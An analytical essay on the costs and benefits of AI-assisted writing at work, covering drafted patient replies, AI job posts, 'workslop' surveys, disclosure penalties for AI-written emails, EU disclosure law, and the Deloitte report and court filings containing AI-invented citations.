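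The early studies found that AI-drafted replies to patients did not save time. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia et al., 2024) found that clinicians at Stanford used about a fifth of the drafts. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026) notes that these drafts had no effect on time but that clinicians reported significantly less workload and exhaustion. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) found that doctors at the University of California, San Diego, who had drafts spent about a fifth more time reading and sent replies nearly a fifth longer. The time they spent replying did not change.

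A good draft can fail to help. For example, a patient might ask whether she can take ibuprofen with her new blood pressure tablets.

| Step | By hand | Usable draft | Unusable draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the patient's message | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Read the 120-word draft | – | 30 s | 30 s |
| Check her record | 40 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| Type a 60-word answer | 90 s | – | 90 s |
| Correct the draft and cut it | – | 40 s | – |
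| Total | 160 s | 140 s | 190 s |

A usable draft saves 20 seconds and an unusable one adds 30, so the tool saves time only if more than 60% of drafts are usable. If the doctor can recognise an unusable draft in five seconds and loses no more time on it, the threshold drops to 20%. Stanford's clinicians used about that share of drafts, which would fit the finding that the time they spent did not change.

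Most of the work in this example is finding out which tablets the patient takes and whether the patient's kidneys are healthy. The doctor has to do this even if the draft is perfect, because she can't know that until she has checked. She could save 40 seconds by skipping the check. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) report a simulation in which they planted errors in some of the drafts that primary care doctors reviewed. Most of the doctors missed any given error.

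Newer models write better drafts than those of 2023, and a system that searches the patient's record could show the relevant test result beside the draft. This would shorten the most time-consuming steps. But Sucharitrak, whose literature search ran to June 2026, still lists a single-group study and several reviews as the strongest evidence on drafted replies, while scribes have been tested in randomised trials.

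Drafts may also move work from one person to another. Sucharitrak argues that AI often turns writing into oversight, and that some of this oversight may pass from physicians to nurses and assistants. If a nurse checks the drafts before the doctor sees them, the doctor's log shows time saved even when the clinic as a whole saves none.

### Whether patients mind

Patients seem to like AI-drafted replies, though slightly less when told that AI wrote them. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which more than 1,400 members of a Duke patient panel read replies to invented medical questions. A clinician wrote some of the replies and AI wrote others, and the researchers varied what they told people about the author. Satisfaction was about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale for the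 AI replies, which were longer and more detailed. Telling people that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by about 0.1 points.

If the two effects add up, an AI reply labeled as AI-written would still score higher than a clinician's. But participants were judging replies to someone else's imagined problem. A patient waiting for her own scan results may care much more about whether her doctor wrote the reply. Satisfaction is also a poor test of whether the medical advice was right, since few patients can check it.

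Few patients object to being recorded. Fewer than 10% declined at UCLA, and only 22 patients (0.08%) declined in Wisconsin. None of the 39 patients surveyed in Singapore was uncomfortable with the scribe, and 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. The large gap between the two American refusal rates may have to do with how clinicians asked. If a doctor asks in a rush, just before starting to record, a patient may agree without feeling free to refuse.

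### What the duties cost in minutes

Doctors have to ask patients before recording a visit with an AI scribe. The UCLA trial required verbal consent and tracked refusals, according to BiotechHunter's copy of its registration, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*. California law also generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. The published savings per note don't include the time this takes, because the doctor asks during the visit and the software counts only time spent on the note.

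None of the trials timed the request for consent, so this estimate is rough. Suppose asking takes 15 seconds, 90 of 100 patients agree, and the scribe saves 78 seconds on each of their notes, as estimated from the UCLA trial. The doctor saves 90 × 78 = 7,020 seconds and spends 1,500 asking, for a net saving of 55 seconds per patient. Asking therefore uses about a fifth of the time saved, or less if patients who come often need only a brief reminder.

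Ensuring accuracy can take much more time. The trials' figures already include the checking physicians chose to do. If a clinic required one more minute of checking per AI note, the remaining saving would fall from 55 seconds per patient to about one second.

Whether that extra minute is worthwhile depends on the errors it would catch. If the scribe saves 78 seconds (1.3 minutes) per note but lets through one additional error per hundred notes, it breaks even when each error wastes 1.3 ÷ 0.01 = 130 minutes. A wrong pronoun wastes far less time than that, but a missed allergy that puts someone in hospital does far more harm than the loss of 130 minutes. The patient bears most of that harm, so minutes are the wrong unit for the worst errors.

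Telling patients that AI drafted a reply takes the doctor almost no time, because the software can add a standard sentence. The drawbacks are the small drop in satisfaction and perhaps extra messages from patients who want to know whether a person has read theirs. Since 2025, California has required such a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them. To leave out the notice, a clinic there needs clinician time for that review, and in the ibuprofen example reading, checking and correcting the draft take 110 of the 140 seconds.

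## Costs passed on to readers: job posts and low-quality AI documents

Longer AI drafts can take more of readers' time in any office, not only in a clinic. Text takes much less effort to write with AI, but colleagues read no faster than before and still have to work out what a document means for them and whether it is right.

Economists call a burden like this an externality, because it falls on someone other than the person who causes it. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) applies the term to programming, where a contributor can generate a submission with little effort, but a reviewer with the right expertise then has to check it. Better models remove only part of this burden, because accurate submissions also take time to read. In October 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, reported that invented security reports had largely disappeared, but that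 accurate AI-assisted reports still arrived in high volume.

### Thirty minutes saved, forty lost

Suppose a project manager sends a weekly update to ten colleagues. Writing it with AI, including prompting and checking, takes her 15 minutes instead of 45. But the AI version is 480 words longer than hers would have been, which adds two minutes of reading at 240 words a minute, and each colleague spends another two minutes working out which parts matter. The manager saves 30 minutes and her colleagues lose 40 in total, so the team is ten minutes worse off, though a study that timed only the manager would record a saving of two thirds.

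The team breaks even if each of the ten readers spends three extra minutes on the update, because that uses up the 30 minutes saved in writing it. At four extra minutes per reader, the team would gain ten minutes if the update went to five people and lose more than six hours if it went to 100.

The manager can avoid most of this by cutting the draft. If ten minutes of editing brings it back to the usual length and focus, she still saves 20 minutes and her readers lose nothing. With ten readers, a minute of editing is worthwhile if it saves each of them more than six seconds.

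### More job posts, but no more hires

The best evidence that AI writing tools can harm readers more than they help writers comes from hiring. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) reports a field experiment on a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming or copy editing. In June and July 2023, the platform randomly assigned 181,962 new employers to two groups as they started writing their first job post. One group could describe the job in a sentence or two and get a full draft from an AI model, while the other wrote their posts as usual. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*.

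About three quarters of the employers who were offered an AI-written draft of their job post accepted it, and most of them published it with few or no changes. One employer wanted an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in certain business media. The AI draft restated the request and added that the ideal candidate should have research skills, attention to detail and time management skills, requirements that would fit almost any office job.

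| Outcome | No AI draft offered | AI draft offered |
|---|---|---|
| Posts published per 1,000 employers | 248 | 304 |
| Minutes spent writing each post | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Median length of a post | 56 words | 88 words |
| Applications per 1,000 employers | 4,051 | 5,233 |
| Share of posts that led to a hire | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| Employers who hired someone, per 1,000 | 48 | 48 |

With AI drafts, employers spent 44% less time writing each job post and published about a fifth more posts, but they hired no more people. Jobseekers sent roughly 110 applications for every employer who hired, compared with 85 without the drafts.

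The table also allows a rough comparison of time saved and lost. For every 1,000 employers, those who published a post spent about 640 fewer minutes writing in total, and jobseekers wrote 1,182 more applications. If an application takes longer than about half a minute, jobseekers lost more time than employers saved. In a revised version of the paper, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), Wiles and Horton estimate that jobseekers' loss per post was six times the value of employers' time savings.

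Wiles and Horton explain the missing hires partly by a change in who posted. When a post takes less effort, employers with little interest in hiring are more likely to publish one, perhaps just to see who applies. This could explain the whole result only if almost none of the additional posts led to a hire. If none of the 56 did, there would be 48 hires from 304 posts, a rate of 15.8%, which is almost the same as the measured 15.7%. If they had led to hires at even half the normal rate, they would have produced about five. In that case, the AI drafts must have prevented about five hires, a tenth of the total, among employers who would have posted anyway.

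The other part of Wiles and Horton's explanation is that AI made posts less specific. An employer who writes the post herself might ask for four years' experience with a particular programming language, while the model tended to produce a vaguer description. They found that posts in the AI group resembled one another more, but found no sign that the applicants were less able in general, so the problem seems to have been how well applicants fit the particular jobs.

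Employers in the AI group also contacted fewer applicants, about 1.35 per post instead of 1.6. Wiles and Horton see this as a sign that these employers cared less about hiring. But an employer who wants to hire will also contact fewer people if fewer of the applicants suit the job, and this result doesn't show how much of the drop each explanation accounts for.

Jobseekers also lost a way of recognising serious employers. Without AI, a long and detailed post usually meant that someone had spent time on it. The AI-drafted posts were all about the same length, and Wiles told MIT Sloan that the tool broke this relationship. She suggests charging employers a small fee, perhaps ten cents or a dollar, to use the tool. That might deter people who are only browsing, but it wouldn't make the posts more specific. A current model could help with that by prompting employers for the skills the job needs.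 It probably couldn't make detail a sign of effort again, because a detailed post would then be quick to write too.

Employers may accept a draft that is worse than what they would have written. In a shorter account of the experiment, Wiles and Horton (2024) cite research in which people sometimes accepted bad AI suggestions. Editing takes immediate effort, and the employer may never find out that a better post would have attracted the right person.

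### The workslop survey

Inside a firm, the reader is usually a colleague. In September 2025, researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to advance a task. An example would be a well-formatted report that omits the one fact the project depends on. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), published in Harvard Business Review, describes their survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers.

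Forty percent of survey respondents had received workslop in the past month. They estimated that it made up 15.4% of the content they received at work, and reported spending an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each incident. Many thought less of the sender afterwards.

The researchers used these answers and respondents' salaries to estimate a cost of $186 a month, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers. The annual figure is consistent with the monthly one only if the $186 applies to the 41% of workers who receive workslop (10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12 = $9.2 million). BetterUp presents the $186 as the monthly cost per employee, but the average across all employees is about $76.

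In the same survey, 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*). This is better evidence that the problem exists than the recipients' answers are, because people have little reason to invent such an admission. Recipients had to guess whether AI was involved, and may blame AI for any document that annoys them.

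The time estimates are weaker. Someone who tries to recall an instance of workslop will probably remember a bad one, which raises the average. The figures also leave out the time saved by good AI documents, because the definition covers only bad ones. BetterUp also has a commercial interest. Its chief executive, Alexi Robichaux, co-wrote the 2026 article, and in an infographic about the survey, BetterUp recommends its own platform as the remedy.

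*Workslop* (2026), a later paper by members of the same team, reports that 38% of a sample of 962 desk workers had received workslop. These workers spent about 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. Averaged over all workers, that is 1.3 hours a month, or about 0.75% of full-time hours. American workers in mid-2026 reported that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours. If both figures were right and covered similar people, dealing with workslop would use up about a third of the saving.

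But workers might have lost most of those 3.4 hours even without AI, since they also had to sort out colleagues' poor memos before 2022. Alex Liebscher of BetterUp said in AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* that an incident took about 20 minutes more than it would have if the sender had not used AI. That is about a sixth of the reported one hour and 56 minutes. If the same share applies to the monthly figure, the additional loss is about 13 minutes per worker a month, or 0.13% of working hours. This smaller figure is also uncertain, because respondents can only guess what the sender would have written without AI, but it is the relevant one for judging how much of readers' time AI takes up.

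### Measurements from outside BetterUp

A 2026 survey at JetBrains, a company that makes software development tools, offers evidence from outside BetterUp. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55% of the 299 respondents had handled work from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. They lost a mean of 1.6 hours a week to it. The share was 73% among team leads and 50% among other staff, probably because more people send work to team leads.

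This is about seven hours a month, twice the time reported in the *Workslop* paper. However, the question covered all suspected AI material, including good documents that people would have had to read anyway. Technical staff at JetBrains also reported a median saving of ten hours a week from AI coding agents, so the time spent on colleagues' material looks modest by comparison. Both figures are self-reports from volunteers at a firm that builds AI tools, and most of its work isn't office correspondence.

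None of these surveys timed anyone reading. To better measure the time readers lose, a firm could randomly send half of its staff an AI-drafted report and the other half a version written without AI, then time how long each group takes to answer questions about it.

### When AI saves readers time

AI can also make text easier to read. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers. Those who got software help with their writing were 8% more likely to find work, and the researchers found no evidence that employers were less satisfied with the people they hired. They suggest that clearer writing helps employers see what an applicant can do. The results may differ from those for job posts because jobseekers supplied the facts and the software improved the wording, while the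 job-post model had to fill a page from two sentences.

Employers outside the main English-speaking countries received nearly two more applications per post with AI-drafted job posts, although applicants then turned down their offers more often.

Readers can also use AI to summarize what they receive. In the project manager's case, if a summary cuts each reader's additional reading from four minutes to one, the ten readers lose ten minutes in total instead of 40, and the team saves 20 minutes overall. But if the manager only has five points to make, sending them directly would be simpler than having one model expand them into a page and her colleagues use another to reduce the page to five points.

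AI summaries can also pass work back to the writer. One of the 1,534 Microsoft employees surveyed for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) described a colleague who had AI summarise a document and then asked its author whether the summary was correct.

### What a sender owes readers

These complaints rest on the ethical claim that a sender owes readers care in proportion to the time she asks of them. A two-line reply to one person needs little care. A report that 50 people each spend ten minutes reading takes up more than eight hours of their time, so half an hour spent shortening and checking it is a reasonable minimum.

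Choudhuri and colleagues asked office workers what counts as good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. About 64% of respondents said the sender should read and verify the work first, and 19% objected to senders who save effort by leaving the checking to the recipient. Some added that the depth of checking should depend on the harm an error could do. These answers don't show how often colleagues fall short of these expectations.

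Having the sender check a document can save the team time. If she spends five minutes tracing a figure to its source, ten readers don't each have to do the same, which would take 50 minutes in total. If everyone assumes that someone else has checked, the error gets through. A note asking readers to verify the text doesn't solve this, and some Microsoft employees resented such notes. They were more tolerant of rough AI drafts when the sender explained what the draft was for and what she would still check herself.

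Within a firm, the employer pays for everybody's hours, so there is some force to the objection that a badly edited report is inefficient but doesn't wrong anyone. Still, a colleague who has to stay late to make sense of the report loses some of her own time. The objection doesn't apply to jobseekers, because nobody pays them to answer posts from employers who don't intend to hire.

Niederhoffer and colleagues put most of the blame on management. In their survey, 41% of employees said that leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions, and senders mainly blamed having too much work. An overworked employee may have little choice but to send the first draft. The manager who sets the workload then shares the duty to readers, and can meet it by allowing time for editing or asking for fewer documents.

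The organisation still gains if the writer's net time saving is larger than the extra time all readers spend plus the expected losses from missed errors. This is most likely when a text has few readers, or when it is no longer than the writer would have made it without AI. The organisation can also gain when the text replaces something that takes longer than reading it. If AI meeting notes let five people skip an hour-long meeting and each spends five minutes reading them, the firm saves more than four and a half hours. But *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes AI meeting notes that can omit who has to do what, and when fewer people attend, fewer can notice the omission.

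## Managers' emails: honesty, disclosure and trust

An AI-written email can do harm even if it wastes none of its readers' time. If a team learns that AI wrote most of its manager's congratulations, it may think less of the message and of her, even if the text is short and has no mistakes.

Peter Cardon of the University of Southern California and Anthony Coman of the University of Florida studied how 1,158 full-time American professionals judge AI-assisted emails (Dolan, 2025, *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*). Each participant saw one of eight scenarios with an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The sender was either the participant or the participant's supervisor. The researchers told participants how much AI had helped, which ranged from light editing to writing a full draft from a short prompt.

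| Participants who considered | Low AI assistance | High AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor to be the author | 93% | 25% (prompt not shown) |
| The supervisor to be sincere | 83% | 40–52% |
| The message to be professional | 95% | 69–73% |

The sincerity and professionalism figures come from *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, the University of Florida's summary of the study. About 145 people saw each scenario, so chance could shift the highest percentages by roughly four points and those near 50% by up to eight. The gap in sincerity is larger, at least 31 points.

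Participants rated the heavily AI-assisted emails no less effective than the others, and sometimes slightly more effective. Heavy AI use mainly lowered their opinion of the supervisor, who seemed less caring and less confident. Some called the supervisor lazy or dishonest, and others said a manager should be able to write a simple email without help. A majority still said they were comfortable with AI writing this kind of message.

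Participants were also much more lenient about their own use of AI. When they imagined sending the email themselves, their ratings were similar at every level of assistance. A manager who asks herself whether she would mind an AI-assisted email is therefore likely to underestimate how much her staff will mind.

The study has no email written without AI, so the 83% doesn't show whether light AI editing does any harm. Participants also judged a hypothetical supervisor from one email, whereas people who have worked with a manager for years have better evidence of whether she cares about them.

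*Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing* (Coman and Cardon, 2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, had 887 working adults rate three types of AI-generated workplace message, some with a disclosure of AI use and some without. Participants generally liked the messages either way, but rated them less sincere and caring when AI use was disclosed, particularly if the text came from ChatGPT. AI use may do the most harm in apologies. Glikson and Asscher (2023) found that people considered apology emails less authentic, and were less willing to forgive, when the sender had used AI.

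### The size of the disclosure penalty

The *disclosure penalty* is the trust or esteem a sender loses when readers learn that AI helped write a message. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona measured it in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output.

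In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann tested something closer to an office email than those three examples. They showed 94 people a managing director's letter dismissing a warehouse worker and told half of them that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Average trust in him was 2.38 among those who were told and 2.81 among the rest, a drop of 15%, or 0.46 standard deviations. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who wasn't told trusts him more about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure made no difference.

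With so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice that size. A second experiment with the same design found the same pattern, which makes a chance result less likely.

In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) studied how people judge workers who use AI, but did not show participants any messages. According to Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 1,215 participants read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than both other groups. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference.

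In another of their experiments, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI. Participants considered AI users slightly better suited to one such job, sending personalised emails. This doesn't contradict Cardon and Coman's result, because the participants were choosing someone to send the emails. An employer may be happy to hire someone who uses AI to send 200 personalised emails a day, even if the recipients are less impressed.

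The most useful contrary evidence comes from a 2026 experiment by Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, in which 547 people read a message in favour of remote work, either as a work email or as a social media post. The researchers then told them who had written it and asked them to rate their trust in the sender from 1 to 7.

| Stated author | Work email | Social media post |
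|---|---|---|
| The sender alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| The sender, with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

AI help made no statistically significant difference for the work email, although the margin of error includes a loss of up to about 0.4 points. This result probably differs from Cardon and Coman's because of the message and the kind of help. The email argued for remote work and was not personal, and the label said that the sender had used AI to refine and present his own thoughts.

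The 1.4-point drop for the email written by AI alone is very large, at about 1.1 standard deviations. But that email was also labelled as written without the sender's assistance or oversight, so part of the drop must be a reaction to someone sending a message he hadn't checked. Participants were also less inclined to use the information in that email.

Disclosing AI use seems to do the most harm in personal messages. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analysed 990 responses and found that disclosure lowered ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, most sharply for social and interpersonal writing. For news articles, which are less personal, Prajod and Cools (2026) found in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* that not every disclosure reduces trust, though their study had only 40 participants.

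### Lenient readers and unsuspecting ones

Readers who use AI themselves are more forgiving of its use, but probably not completely. Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that the same experiments found a smaller fall among people with positive views of AI. In a hiring task that Reif and colleagues ran with 1,718 participants, those who never used AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. A manager in a software company may therefore lose less trust by disclosing AI use than one in a town hall.

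People lose more trust in someone whose AI use is exposed than in someone who discloses it. Schilke told Ober that trust falls furthest when a third party exposes the use, for example with a detection program. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people viewed open use more favourably than secret use when they compared the two directly. But an employee who gets one email has nothing to compare it with, and sees only that her boss used AI.

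Most readers don't suspect that AI wrote a message. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed more than 1,300 Americans AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology. On the University of Michigan website, Molnar describes a clear penalty when participants knew that AI had written the message. Participants who were told nothing about the author formed positive impressions and assumed that a person had written it, according to Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*. Even participants who used AI for their own writing made this assumption. This finding casts doubt on the University of Florida's statement that employees can often detect AI-generated messages.

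Colleagues in offices where AI is widely used may be more alert to AI-written messages. In Choudhuri and colleagues' survey of Microsoft employees, 15% of respondents described looking for signs of human attention when a sender hadn't explained how they had used AI. About half of these respondents treated stock phrases and formatting as a sign that nobody had reviewed the text. Such readers will catch some AI messages but will also suspect some that a person wrote.

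A manager who cares only about her reputation therefore has a reason to hide her use of AI. Suppose she loses one unit of trust if she discloses it and two if she is found out. For a single email, she loses less trust on average by hiding it, as long as the chance of discovery is below 50%. Hiding becomes riskier over many emails. If each of 50 messages has a 2% chance of discovery, the chance that staff find out at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%, and they may then doubt the other 49 as well.

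### The argument from sincerity

Reputation is one consideration and honesty is another, since a manager can mislead her staff without ever getting caught. The ethical argument against AI-written personal messages has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some messages matter partly because they show that the sender paid attention to the reader.
2. A sender who hides that AI wrote such a message misleads the reader about that attention.
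3. Disclosing that AI wrote it removes some of the message's value.
4. So for such messages, the sender can't honestly have both the whole time saving and the full value of the message.

It makes no difference to the reader whether the sender or a model wrote a routine scheduling note, because nobody reads "the meeting is now at three" for signs of care. Consistent with this, the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that using AI for practical tasks, such as organising schedules, drew far less criticism than using it for social ones.

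Recipients don't care who wrote much of what a secretary drafts. A supplier who gets a letter confirming an order cares about the order, not whether the director wrote the letter. But when the director sends condolences to the family of an employee who has died, the family may care a great deal whether the director or a secretary chose the words.

Whether a manager misleads staff by not disclosing that AI drafted an email depends on what they assume. Audiences know that presidents have speechwriters, so a president who doesn't mention his isn't deceiving anyone. He also decides to give the speech, usually works on the text, and commits himself to it in public. A manager who sends an AI draft after typing one line has done much less, and her staff have no convention that would lead them to expect it.

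The condolence letter is a harder case because the family may well believe that the director wrote it. If they do, a letter by his secretary misleads them about how much attention he gave them, just as an AI letter would. The objection therefore applies to both letters, although the secretary at least thought about the family. It seems more consistent to accept that some ghostwriting was already a little dishonest. AI makes the same shortcut available to every manager, including those who never had a secretary.

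Everyone may still come to expect managers to use AI for thank-you notes. Managers who don't disclose it will then no longer mislead anyone, but a thank-you note will be weaker evidence that a manager paid attention, even if she wrote it herself. Detailed job posts lost their value as a sign of employers' effort in much the same way.

A non-native speaker decides what to thank a colleague for, writes it down, and has a model correct the grammar. Her colleague may overestimate her English but is right about how much thought she gave the note. Since that thought matters here rather than the wording, she misleads nobody about anything important, and the argument gives her no duty to disclose her use of AI.

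A rule requiring a manager to disclose AI use could do her real harm, since trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments even when people had used AI only for proofreading. Her readers might mind less than this suggests. According to HR Dive, most of Cardon and Coman's participants accepted AI for polishing style, and one pointed out that some senders lack the skill to write an efficient message.

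The experiments support the premise that disclosure removes some of a message's value, but the penalty may only reflect prejudice against a new tool. Schilke and Reimann's explanation partly supports this objection. They argue that readers first see AI use as unusual, which makes them question the sender's commitment and authenticity. As AI becomes routine, readers may stop doing so. In a preliminary study, 76 of 130 people found it inappropriate that a human resources manager used ChatGPT to shortlist candidates, so a large minority already had no concerns. However, Schilke and Reimann measured these perceptions without varying them separately, so the order in which they arise is uncertain.

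Familiarity with AI can't fully remove the loss of trust if readers are right to infer that a manager paid less attention. A manager who spent one minute on a message that seems to have taken ten did pay less attention, and that will still be true when everyone uses AI. Disclosing the use of a speechwriter, by contrast, does little harm to trust, because audiences already expect it.

The conclusion is narrower than it may look, because a manager can use AI and still think about her staff. Suppose a good congratulatory email takes her ten minutes, six to remember what each person did and four to find the words. With a one-line prompt, she can send a generic version after one minute and save nine. If she still spends the six minutes remembering and gives the model those details, prompting and checking take perhaps two more, so she saves two minutes and her staff are right to believe that she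 thought about them. To save the other seven minutes, she has to send the generic version, which either misleads her staff about how much thought she gave them or, if she is open about how she wrote it, means less to them.

The argument also assumes that the manager would otherwise write the message herself, but a manager with 60 staff may be choosing between an AI-assisted thank-you note and none. A note that discloses AI help is worth less than a personal one, but it can still be better than no note.

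### What the law requires

The law leaves nearly all decisions about disclosing AI use in emails to senders and their employers. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires an organisation or professional that uses AI to generate or alter text to disclose this if it publishes the text "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest".

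Text is exempt from disclosure if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For example, a food company that uses AI to write a public warning about a contaminated product has to say so, unless someone reviews the warning and the company takes editorial responsibility for it. Uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crimes are also exempt.

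The rule applies only to text that is published, is meant to inform the public, and concerns a matter of public interest. Most internal email falls outside it, so no exception is needed. A manager who congratulates her team isn't publishing anything or informing the public, and the team's sales target is rarely a matter of public interest.

Article 50 also requires companies that supply AI systems to mark generated text in a form that software can detect, except where the system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to give suppliers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to do this. A colleague opening an email would not see such a mark.

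Suppliers must also design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This could matter for office email as AI agents start to answer messages on their own. A client is probably dealing directly with an AI system if no person reads or sends the reply, but probably not if a manager asks AI for a draft and sends it herself.

Some narrower laws go further, such as California's rule for clinical messages to patients. For ordinary office email, the employer decides whether to require disclosure. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann describe three options: leave disclosure to individuals, make it mandatory, or build a workplace where people see AI use as normal. They expect the third to reduce the loss of trust that comes with disclosure.

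A mandatory disclosure rule is unfair to employees who comply, because they suffer the trust penalty while those who hide their AI use don't. Schilke and Reimann therefore recommend strict enforcement and mention AI detectors as a tool. But if a detector wrongly flagged 2% of emails that people wrote themselves, it would flag about one email a week from an employee who writes 50 a week without AI.

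A rule based on the type of message would fit the evidence better than labelling every AI-assisted email. The University of Florida's summary recommends AI for reminders and factual announcements, and minimal use for praise, motivation and personal feedback. An employer could ask managers to supply the substance of personal messages themselves, and drop the disclosure requirement for routine ones. The non-native speaker would then not have to label every email.

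### How much office writing is personal in this sense

There is no good figure for the share of office writing that readers value partly for the sender's attention. O\*NET and telemetry don't distinguish an email that reprimands someone from one that confirms a delivery date, and Anthropic's count of email drafts leaves out what people write without Claude, which may include their most personal messages. A firm could get a rough figure by giving staff a random sample of the emails they had received and asking them to mark those they would mind AI having written.

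Until someone does this, we can only guess the share, but even a generous guess implies a fairly small loss of time. In Microsoft's randomised trial, offering workers Copilot reduced their recorded email time by 1.4 hours a week. If a tenth of that saving came from personal messages and workers gave up all of it, they would lose about eight minutes a week. If the share were three tenths, they would lose about 25 minutes, or 1% of a 40-hour week.

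The real loss is probably smaller, because many personal messages are short, and AI saved only about 3% of the time on short emails both at Trane Technologies and in the British government's observed tasks. A manager who writes a three-line thank-you note herself gives up a few seconds. AI could save much more time on performance reviews and redundancy letters, which are longer, but their readers are also likely to care whether the manager put thought into them.

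## Confidential information and responsibility for errors

Sending a client a report without checking what AI added can lose the sender money. In 2025, Deloitte Australia repaid part of its fee for a government report that cited nonexistent books and articles.

### The Deloitte report

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules for penalising jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The department published the final report in July 2025.

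Neither Deloitte nor the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations noticed the errors before publication. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, told Fortune (2025) that he had alerted the media. A journalist then put an academic's concerns to the department on 22 August, according to correspondence the department released. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title, to support a point about modular software design that has little to do with the article's argument. According to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025), the report also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

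The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. On 2 September, Deloitte told the Finance department that its staff had also used AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department replied on 8 September that Deloitte had apologised for the citations but had never told it that AI was the cause. Deloitte also admitted that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

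Deloitte sent a corrected version on 26 September. It removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and mentioned the agreed AI tool in the methodology section. The department demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract's value.

Deloitte said its findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, but the department had paid for independent assurance, and careful checking is a large part of that. If a consultant costs A$300 an hour, the refund alone would have paid for 325 hours of checking, enough for 3,900 references at five minutes each.

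### Invented cases in court filings

Court filings provide a better count of such errors than consultants' reports do, because judges and opposing lawyers check the citations and judges record what they find. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations, so it omits errors that nobody noticed. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

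American Legal Blogger (2026) reports that 496 of the 1,598 cases listed in early June, or about 31%, involved licensed lawyers. In many of the others, people represented themselves.

The number of new cases has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. The latest figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions, but he attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

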